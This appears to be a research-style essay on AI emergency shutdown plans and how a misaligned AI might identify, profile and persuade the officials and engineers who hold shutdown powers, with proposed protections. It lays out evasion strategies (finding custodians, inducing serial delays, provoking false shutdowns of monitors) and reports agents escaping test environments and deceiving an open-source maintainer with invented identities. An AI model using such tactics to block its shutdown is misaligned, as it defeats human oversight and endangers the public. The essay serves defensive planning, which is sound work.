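# How a misaligned AI could target the people who hold emergency powers over it, and what protects them

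## Emergency plans for AI and the people who hold them

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. The fault may be minor, as when a program finds a way to score well on a test without doing the task, or serious, if a capable system works against the people in charge of it. Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside human control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts almost the same definition from the International AI Safety Report. It separates cases where control is costly to regain, for which governments and companies need a response plan, from cases where regaining it is impossible, for which only prevention can help.

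Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidents and to adversarial AI. An accident might involve many automated systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. For that he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash. An adversarial AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to people's responses. Against such a system he recommends steps of increasing severity, each of which someone must authorise, with more senior people deciding on the harsher ones.

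An emergency plan sets out in advance who may restrict or stop an AI system, on what grounds and by what steps. A custodian is a person who has the authority to order a shutdown under such a plan, or the access needed to carry it out. Custodians include a cabinet secretary with a statutory power and a night-shift engineer who has the credentials to stop the servers. A government-ordered shutdown needs both, because the secretary has no access to the servers and the engineer may have no authority to stop them without instructions.

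Because emergency plans depend on the people who hold them, a misaligned AI has a reason to target those people. Gruetzemacher points to work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, a US research organisation, on security that rests on physical and informational limits no intelligence can get around. The aim is to leave even a superintelligent system with only attacks that carry a serious chance of failure or detection, and he gives human persuasion as an example. If this security works, the AI would have more reason to target the people who hold the plans.

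### One shutdown order from start to finish

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Two days later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down," according to Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

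Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out any order itself. An order would therefore have to pass through a series of people. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated ten days before introduction, gives enough detail to trace an order through them.

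It starts when someone notices. In most cases that would be a member of the company's own staff, looking at a log or an alert. The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, and to companies that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that becomes aware of a "covered incident" has 15 days to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

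- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions, subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without authorisation.

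The last category is much wider than the ordinary meaning of loss of control. It covers an AI that pursues an unintended goal even if nobody has difficulty regaining control, which makes it closer to a definition of misalignment. The clause on interference is also broad, because it doesn't limit interference to technical means. If an AI deceived the engineer holding a shutdown order, the deception would plausibly count as a covered incident.

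The bill exempts testing, but the Hugging Face breach that prompted it began during an internal evaluation with a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the bill would cover such an incident as an open question.

Fifteen days is a long time in an emergency, and other rules set shorter limits for the worst cases. California's statute, in the copy that CounselStack publishes, also allows 15 days but cuts this to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists a 72-hour limit under New York's RAISE Act and a two-day limit under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies can report sooner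 than these limits require, but they will often decide what officials know and when. Outsiders may be in a worse position than officials. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a developer who spotted a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down.

The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", and the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

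The bill allows a proportionate response because it provides for a range of measures. A company would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to answer requests), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must also consider milder measures: slowing the system, cutting its computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. An official who doubts the evidence can start with a milder measure, but anyone who wants to weaken the response can also recommend one as a moderate-sounding alternative.

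A company that receives an order has to check that it is real, but the bill does not specify how an order is sent, what form it takes, who at the company receives it, or how that person confirms that it came from the Secretary. The department could address these points in its rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill tells it to publish within 180 days, but it is not required to address them.

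The bill's provisions push a company to obey an emergency order first and question it afterwards. The company must act "as soon as practicable", and defying the order can bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the petition does not suspend the order, and it fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court for review within 60 days. Fines come only after notice and a hearing, and the Secretary must take good-faith efforts to comply into account, so a company that spent half an hour confirming an order would probably not be fined. But a duty manager who receives the order at three in the morning may still fear that stopping to confirm it will lead to a fine.

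The engineers who carry out the order must preserve the model's weights and operational records, so a shutdown under the bill need not destroy the system. The company must also notify operators and users as far as it can. Someone then confirms to the Secretary that the company has complied. The department must verify this by audit, operational data, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered.

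So the bill thoroughly checks that the company obeyed the order, but not that the order came from the government. The department might discover a forgery when it received confirmation of a shutdown it had never ordered, but the system would already be off.

None of this is law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair eight days earlier, wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January.

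### California's proposal and the question of who decides

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published a report whose recommendations would let California order the immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency. Companies would also have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models. The Governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), credits the report to the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the California Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. On that account, the decision to shut down a model would fall first to the company's managers and then to state officials.

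Under California's proposal, state officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of loss of human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal bill would instead require Homeland Security to find that something had already happened. California's power is meant to be usable before the damage occurs, but officials would have to act on a forecast, which is easier to manipulate in either direction than a finding about an event.

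An order would take effect immediately, pending judicial review, though the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. The judge hearing that request would therefore be a kind of custodian too, able to undo a shutdown on short notice and on contested technical evidence. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order. The proposal would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

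California has no such power today, and the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Legislators could file bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can use the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The objection is partly right about H.R. 9917. The bill names the person who decides, but it names no company officer to receive the order or answer for carrying it out. The grounds for acting are even vaguer, because "a goal that is not a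 goal intended by the developer" could describe many ordinary software failures.

What an order shuts off may be the hardest of these questions to settle in a written plan. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest systems. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order became a global shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

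This legal dispute has practical consequences for custodians. An engineer who can't tell whether an order is lawful, or what it covers, has reasonable grounds to wait. A fake order also doesn't stand out when nobody has settled what a normal one looks like.

China has put more of its emergency procedure in writing. Zhang and colleagues describe September 2025 guidelines for emergencies in generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of the country's general emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues add that Chinese regulation still mainly addresses content and security harms and that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped.

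### Why custodians will hesitate

Stopping one company's model for an afternoon is a modest step, at least if no hospitals or power grids depend on it. If a system has already copied itself beyond its developer's machines, governments might consider much harsher measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global reach.

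One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody can know the effect without trying it, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and the large computing facilities that would be the main targets may be among the better shielded buildings. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. They might also damage the power grid more than the AI, and people would need the grid to keep fighting. Vermeer's condition for using this option is that "the cure was not worse than the disease."

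Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and coordinate, but it would also severely disrupt essential services, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so much redundancy. The remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to hunt the rogue system or to crowd it out by consuming the computing resources it needs. Vermeer regards this as speculative and notes that people might lose control of those programs too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis.

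Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his findings do not show that every shutdown is ruinous. They do show that decisions become more harmful the longer custodians wait. An official who declines to stop a single system on thin evidence may later have to choose among measures that harm millions of people. Yet at each point, the next measure up is harmful enough to justify asking for more evidence. Such hesitation is reasonable, and a misaligned AI would only need to encourage it.

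Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary emergency shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable. He therefore counts food reserves, pharmaceutical supply and spare capacity in the power system as part of preparing for loss of control. His claim is plausible, but he supports it with argument rather than experimental results.

### Blocked shutdowns and false shutdowns

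An AI trying to interfere with an emergency plan could keep custodians from carrying out a needed shutdown (a blocked shutdown) or trick or pressure them into an unnecessary one (a false shutdown).

A misaligned AI could benefit from blocking its own shutdown because it would keep running. It could also use the emergency plan to cause a false shutdown of another system, such as a competitor or a system that monitors it. A false shutdown could harm whoever relied on the target. It could also make the plan harder to use later, because officials who have publicly switched off a harmless system at great expense will demand stronger evidence the next time.

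Public debate about kill switches has focused on a related danger, that someone with real authority will give an order they shouldn't. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the power in the Lieu and Moran bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a real emergency. He worries about government judgement and side effects on industry, which would be concerns even if no AI ever deceived an official. The remedies for misuse and deception overlap only in part. Courts and reports to Congress restrain an official who misuses the power, but they do little about an impostor, who never appears before a court or Congress. The possibility of outside abuse also came up early. In 2024, Slashdot reported on a proposal for AI chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and noted the implication that criminals could target a badly built switch.

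A safeguard against false orders can make needed orders easier to block, and vice versa. If a company will act only on an order that two officials have signed, someone must fool both to forge or extract a false order, but can block a needed one by delaying or misleading only the weaker of the two. If either official can act alone, false orders become easier to produce and needed ones harder to block. Similarly, setting aside an hour to confirm an order protects against forgery but gives a dangerous system another hour to operate.

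Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed threat depends on the emergency measure. If engineers wrongly suspend a commercial model but keep its weights, they can switch it back on after losing some hours of service. Wrongly leaving a dangerous system running may do harm that can't be undone. There is therefore a good case for making small, reversible measures easy to order, but that case weakens as the measures get larger. Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure because of the harm a false alarm would do, and calls for very strong verification and the highest level of political approval in such cases. If an emergency plan used one standard of proof for everything from suspending an account to shutting down a power grid, that standard would be too strict or too lax for most measures.

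### How custodians differ from everyday approvers

People already approve what AI systems do many times a day, such as when a programmer lets an AI agent run a command or a bank employee releases a payment that software has flagged. Most of their errors come from approving requests out of habit. But the routine also teaches them what a normal request looks like. Their mistakes usually do little harm, and they soon find out about them. If one of them is away, someone else takes the next request.

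Emergency custodians have almost none of this. There are few of them. The federal bill places the decision with one cabinet secretary, one agency director and two officials to consult, and any one company may also have few staff with both the access and the seniority to stop its main product. They seldom act, and some will finish their careers without having given or received a single real order. Their only practice comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the principals of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise can teach officials the procedure, but it can't give them the feel for ordinary cases that the bank employee has, because there are none in this work.

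In an emergency, custodians decide quickly and without all the facts. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than humans can decide. He wants strong verification for the harshest measures, but concedes that it may be unlikely to come quickly. Much of the evidence would come from the company's monitoring systems, which a capable misaligned AI might already have tampered with.

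Because emergency decisions arise only once in several years, requiring two telephone calls and a second signatory for each one adds little burden, though the same checks would be impractical for two hundred requests a day. An organisation with so few custodians can also train and protect each of them individually. But the small number is also a weakness, because an AI that set out to interfere with a shutdown would have only a handful of people to find.

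## Finding out who the custodians are

Before an AI could interfere with a shutdown, it would have to learn which official can order one, which employees can carry it out and who stands in when they are away. If the AI approached the wrong person, that person might report it.

Someone may know which office has an emergency power, for example that a particular cabinet secretary decides on shutdowns. They may also know who holds that office today, or details of that person's private life, such as family, friends, habits and home telephone number. The offices are mostly public, and so are the names of many people who hold them. The private details are not meant to be public, but recent experiments suggest that a language model can piece together many of them.

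### Offices and the people in them

The AI Kill Switch Act names the offices that would decide on a shutdown, and anyone can look up who holds them. Senior officials have long public careers, so keeping their identities secret is unrealistic.

Companies publish less, but new laws are pushing them to publish more. In May 2026 OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has sections on responding to critical safety incidents and on "Allocation of responsibility for risk management". OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders that recommends safeguards, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company's leadership makes the final decisions. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*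 commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

These documents mostly concern decisions about releasing models and choosing safeguards. A reader can work out which executives would probably have a say in an emergency, but not which engineer has the credentials to stop the servers at night.

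The names of senior staff are easy to find. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive advertised on social media for a "head of preparedness", at $555,000 a year plus equity. But this information goes out of date. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the preparedness team's work among senior staff in other teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and that a spokesperson named the executive to whom its research leaders report. If journalists who cover the company can't easily establish who is responsible for what, an AI working only from public sources might also get it wrong.

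Engineers are harder to identify from outside, though their work can reveal their role. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attempt to infer people's occupations from the AI agents they used during simulated workdays. The correct occupation was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. The top guess alone was right in over 80% of cases for managers but almost never for legal workers. A language model chose the agents for each simulated day, so real employees may be less predictable. "Manager" is also a much broader category than "engineer who can shut down the main model".

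### From a name to a private life

Researchers had automated parts of this work before 2026. Heiding and colleagues built AI agents that gathered public information about people and used it to write phishing emails. The agents' profiles were comprehensive for 88% of targets, and people clicked the links in their emails about as often as those in emails written by human experts. But *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey from September 2025, classed most profiling research as semi-automated, because it still took considerable human effort to prepare the data and define what the system should look for.

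In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that finds facts about a person from only a name and an employer or university. They picked 30 first authors at random from a computer science conference, obtained their consent and had people check every fact. With its best model, the system found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15 per person, all correct. The system cost less than $3 per person and took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the experts. The paper's abstract gives about half that time. With another model, the system found 70 facts in five minutes.

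Chen and colleagues acknowledge that academics leave an unusually large public record, so they ran a second test on 30 volunteers with varied occupations and ages. The system found about 68 facts per person, and this time the volunteers checked the results themselves, confirming 92% of what it reported. For one volunteer, it worked out a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single source.

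Thirty people is a small sample, and a security-conscious official may have left much less online than these volunteers had. But the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Chatbots without web search produced only a few facts about each person, almost none of them correct. This is useful to a defender because it means the information came from the web, not the models' memory, and an AI that could not search the web would have learned very little this way.

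### From an anonymous account to a name

A custodian may also have accounts under other names, and may have written more freely on them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can connect such accounts to real people. They didn't want to expose anyone who was hiding, so they mostly used people who had already made the connection public. One test used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the identifying details and gave an AI agent a description of each user. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and usually declined to answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

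The test more relevant to custodians went in the other direction, from a known person to an unknown account. Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the system to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. A separate test with a pool of the same size gave 33%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

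These figures probably overstate the risk to a careful person. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile isn't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that such accounts are much easier to identify than most. Every person in the LinkedIn test also had an account to find, whereas a custodian may have none. People who write less are also harder to identify. In a test on Reddit film discussions, at a setting where 90% of its answers were correct, the system matched about 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

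Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on a set of 125 partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they used AI. Among the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them. Even so, if someone published an account of a shutdown drill with the names removed, the description of what each participant did could be enough to identify some of them.

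Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify "important employees and decision makers" and build rapport with them online, though their experiments did not test the rapport-building. The errors also give defenders some help, because an AI that is wrong about one person in ten will sometimes contact a stranger, and one that gets a personal detail wrong may make a custodian suspicious.

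### Secrecy and accountability

The strongest argument for keeping custodians' names secret is that once an AI has a name, the rest is easy. Chen and colleagues' system started from a name and an affiliation. If an AI doesn't know which of a company's thousands of employees can stop the company's main model, it doesn't know whom to investigate.

Secrecy causes problems in an emergency, though. It would lengthen the delay that ControlAI fears when one developer has to warn another about a dangerous system. An employee who notices something wrong also needs to know whom to tell, and a stranger's claim to be the secret custodian is hard to disprove.

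Secret custodians are also hard to oversee. Legislators and journalists can't ask whether a custodian is competent, has a conflict of interest or has been pressured if they don't know who it is. They may not even discover that the post is empty. Openness helped in the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team. Outsiders knew the team existed, so they could ask what had happened to it, and the company had to answer. A secret custodian can also leave, fall ill or give in to pressure without anyone arranging a replacement.

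This conflict is easier to manage if the rules for disclosing identities differ between the officials who decide on a shutdown and the engineers who carry it out. An official who can order the shutdown of a major service should answer for that decision in public, and a cabinet secretary's identity can't be kept secret anyway. The engineer has less discretion, and the public gains little from knowing the engineer's name. Someone outside the engineer's team still needs to know it, to check that the post is filled by someone fit for it.

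The federal bill leaves room for such an arrangement. Under the U.S. House text, nonpublic information that companies submit to the Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. If the department required companies to file their custodians' names, it could keep the list from the public. Congress and the courts could still review the orders themselves. But the department would then hold a list of custodians at every major developer, and an AI that obtained it would no longer have to search company by company.

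### Ways to hide less than everything

Publishing custodians' roles but not their names keeps some accountability. The public can learn that a company always has two engineers on duty who can stop its model, while an auditor checks who they are. This protects engineers better than executives, whose names and titles appear in the press even if the framework omits them.

Having several people take turns on duty does little to stop an AI from profiling them. At the prices Chen and colleagues report, profiling a pool of 50 engineers would cost less than $150. Rotation helps by making it uncertain who will be on duty. If 12 engineers share the work equally and an AI has gained influence over one of them, that engineer will be on duty for only one shift in 12. But an AI that knows the rota can wait for that shift, so the company would do better to choose who is on duty by lot, shortly before each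 shift, than to follow a fixed pattern. Rotation also requires enough qualified people, and giving 12 engineers the power to stop a system creates more credentials to protect than giving it to three. Rotation isn't possible where a statute gives the decision to one cabinet secretary.

An offline contact list holds the custodians' private numbers on paper or on a device that never connects to a network. This keeps custodians reachable without making their numbers searchable. The list goes out of date as people change telephones and jobs, and someone must deliver each new version by hand and destroy the old one. This is manageable for a few dozen custodians, but an organisation that neglects it may discover during an emergency that the numbers are wrong.

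Removing personal data from public sources protects a custodian's private life even if their name is known. Chen and colleagues helped some volunteers send erasure requests to websites, and the sites removed the original material and later copies of it. Removal doesn't always work this well, because archives may keep old pages, and universities and employers control much of what appears about their staff. All the volunteers in a second test felt that the information was out of their control. Publishers can help by removing hidden data from photographs and documents, such as where a picture was taken, and by not linking a person's accounts.

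Other technical defences did badly in the same study. Chen and colleagues instructed the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, but the models almost never refused. Text planted on personal pages to confuse the system worked at most 0.23% of the time. Even reliable refusals would be a poor defence against a misaligned AI that had decided to do the search for its own purposes.

### When the AI can read internal mail

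An AI working inside the organisation, unlike one outside it, may have legitimate access to records that help identify the custodians. A company directory matches roles to names, and years of email show whom colleagues call when something breaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets out a plan to keep logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Such monitoring might catch an AI looking for custodians, but the AI doing the monitoring could learn a great deal about who they are.

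Withholding names from the public then gives no protection against that AI. Rotation helps only if the rota stays out of shared calendars and messages, and even then the AI may work out who is on duty from who responds to alerts. Offline lists are safer if the numbers on them have never appeared in an email. An organisation that used to circulate numbers by email would need to issue new ones, because the old ones are still in the archive. Removing public data still helps, since work email usually contains less about someone's family and habits than the web does. Personnel files, however, may contain home addresses and emergency contacts, and an AI that analyses engineering logs doesn't need to read them. Anthropic's policy recommends internal compartmentalisation and restrictions on AI systems for other dangers, and the same controls could keep the AI from reading personnel files and duty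 rotas.

An organisation could also add a fictional custodian to its directory, with a telephone number and email address that have no legitimate use. Any message to that person would be a sign that someone was trying to contact the people listed. The real custodians would need to know which entry was false, and the only safe place to record that would be the offline list. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for similar decoys, including fake model weights, that would reveal unauthorised access when someone tried to use them.

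## Persuading a custodian not to act

An AI that had identified a custodian could try to talk that person out of shutting it down. It might not need to lie or make threats, because custodians already have legitimate reasons to hesitate.

The AI's most ambitious aim would be to convince the custodian that stopping it would do more harm than waiting, because the custodian would have to change their mind on a serious question and then defend the new view to colleagues. Raising doubt about the evidence is easier, since the custodian can still believe that dangerous systems should be stopped and only has to suspect that this alert is a monitoring fault. Delay is the easiest aim because it requires no change of belief. The custodian can agree that the system may be dangerous and still decide to look again in an hour.

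A misaligned AI could gain the time it needs by persuading a custodian to accept several short delays. Each delay seems to carry little risk, because the custodian signs no order, overrules nobody and expects to be able to stop the system later. Suppose a dangerous system needs six hours to copy itself beyond its developer's machines. An official who spends two hours on a second analysis, three waiting for a colleague's flight to land and one on legal advice has given it all six, though each wait might look sensible to a later inquiry.

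### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, held 18,978 text conversations. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

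In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues. Participants rated their own view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

The 295 human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on the platform and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. Against them the researchers set models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by supplying information. An earlier study in *Science* had found this the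 most effective strategy for changing attitudes. That study covered 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

Across the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. The debaters moved it 6.0 points less than the AI. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had outperformed them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Coached debaters still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI. The canvassers, who received their issues a week in advance, moved it 5.9 points less than the AI.

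The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion changed people's actions as well as their opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6. The sums are tiny, but the AI was compared with canvassers doing their usual job for a cause they knew well.

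The AI's advantage probably came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

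Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the human persuaders.

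The first version of the paper, from June 2026, made the broader claim that AI was a more capable "conversational persuader" than the most expert humans the researchers could recruit, as quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). The November revision limits the claim to text conversations and to the experts tested. The experiments therefore did not measure how well AI persuades an official who decides by telephone or in person.

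### Would a trained official be harder to persuade?

A trained custodian may firmly believe that dangerous systems should be stopped, and an AI might struggle to change that belief. But the custodian also has to judge whether this particular system is dangerous, and is unlikely to have a firm view on evidence that arrived an hour ago. Thin evidence will leave many custodians barely convinced that they should act, and a small loss of confidence might then be enough to stop them. A custodian who was almost certain would probably still act after the same loss.

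The participants heard one side of the case and had nobody to consult during the conversation. An official can ask a colleague, who may notice what the AI left out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that AI may not have the same advantage over people the listener already knows and trusts. A deputy of ten years who wants the system off may therefore sway an official more than a long, well-informed message from the AI. But familiarity could also help the AI if the official has used it as an assistant every day for a year. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the persuasive effect.

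A written mandate helps by narrowing the question. The participants could hold any opinion they liked, whereas an official with written grounds for action has to decide whether those grounds apply. How much this helps depends on the wording. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act requires an order to be proportionate, and an AI could argue about proportionality at length.

In an open exchange, the official would also know that the message came from the system they may have to switch off, and that the system had an interest in the answer. This is a much stronger warning than a label saying that a message is AI-generated, which did not make messages less persuasive in research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

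The immediate effect matters more here than how quickly it fades, because an AI may need to keep an official on its side for only an afternoon to block a shutdown. The fading would matter if the AI needed that support for a year.

The experiments give a good reason not to make an emergency plan depend on custodians winning an argument with the AI. A custodian who debated the system in writing in front of colleagues would be in the debaters' position, probably with less practice. But the experiments don't show that an AI could talk a trained official out of a shutdown. Nobody tested officials, and a £1 donation is a poor proxy for a decision that could interrupt a national service.

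### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a real person into an unsafe decision and failed. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

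In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source program. The change needed the maintainer's approval, and the agent invented identities to press for it, but the maintainer refused. The Record notes that this agent relied mainly on deceiving people, whereas the models in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed had exploited technical weaknesses.

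Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence at a hard task, which faulty instructions made harder in some runs. On 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, a general security alert about unusual network traffic led staff to the agent. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The first warning to the maintainer came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no role in the project (Reuters, 2026). He posted a public warning about the change, and two accounts run by the agent replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. He told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly.

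Demir then stopped relying on the arguments and tested the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran it in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed his suspicion. The result didn't depend on whose message was more convincing. The public setting also helped, because a passer-by could read the agent's claims and check them. An official who received the same kind of argument privately wouldn't have that help.

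Demir consulted one Anthropic model about code that another had written. That worked here, but a custodian would do better to use a tool from a different developer, because two models from the same developer may share a fault.

The maintainer also had an easier choice than a custodian would. The program stays as it was until a maintainer accepts a change, so doubt and delay both worked against the agent. With a custodian, they would work in the AI's favor, because the dangerous system keeps running until the custodian acts.

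A less serious episode comes closer to a dispute over a shutdown. SC Media reports that GitHub, which hosts the program, suspended an account an AI agent was using, and that the agent then appealed. In effect, the agent was asking people to lift a restriction on it.

A single refusal is weak evidence of how often such pressure would succeed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and its evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which an emergency plan can make less dependent on luck.

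### Leaving less to argue about

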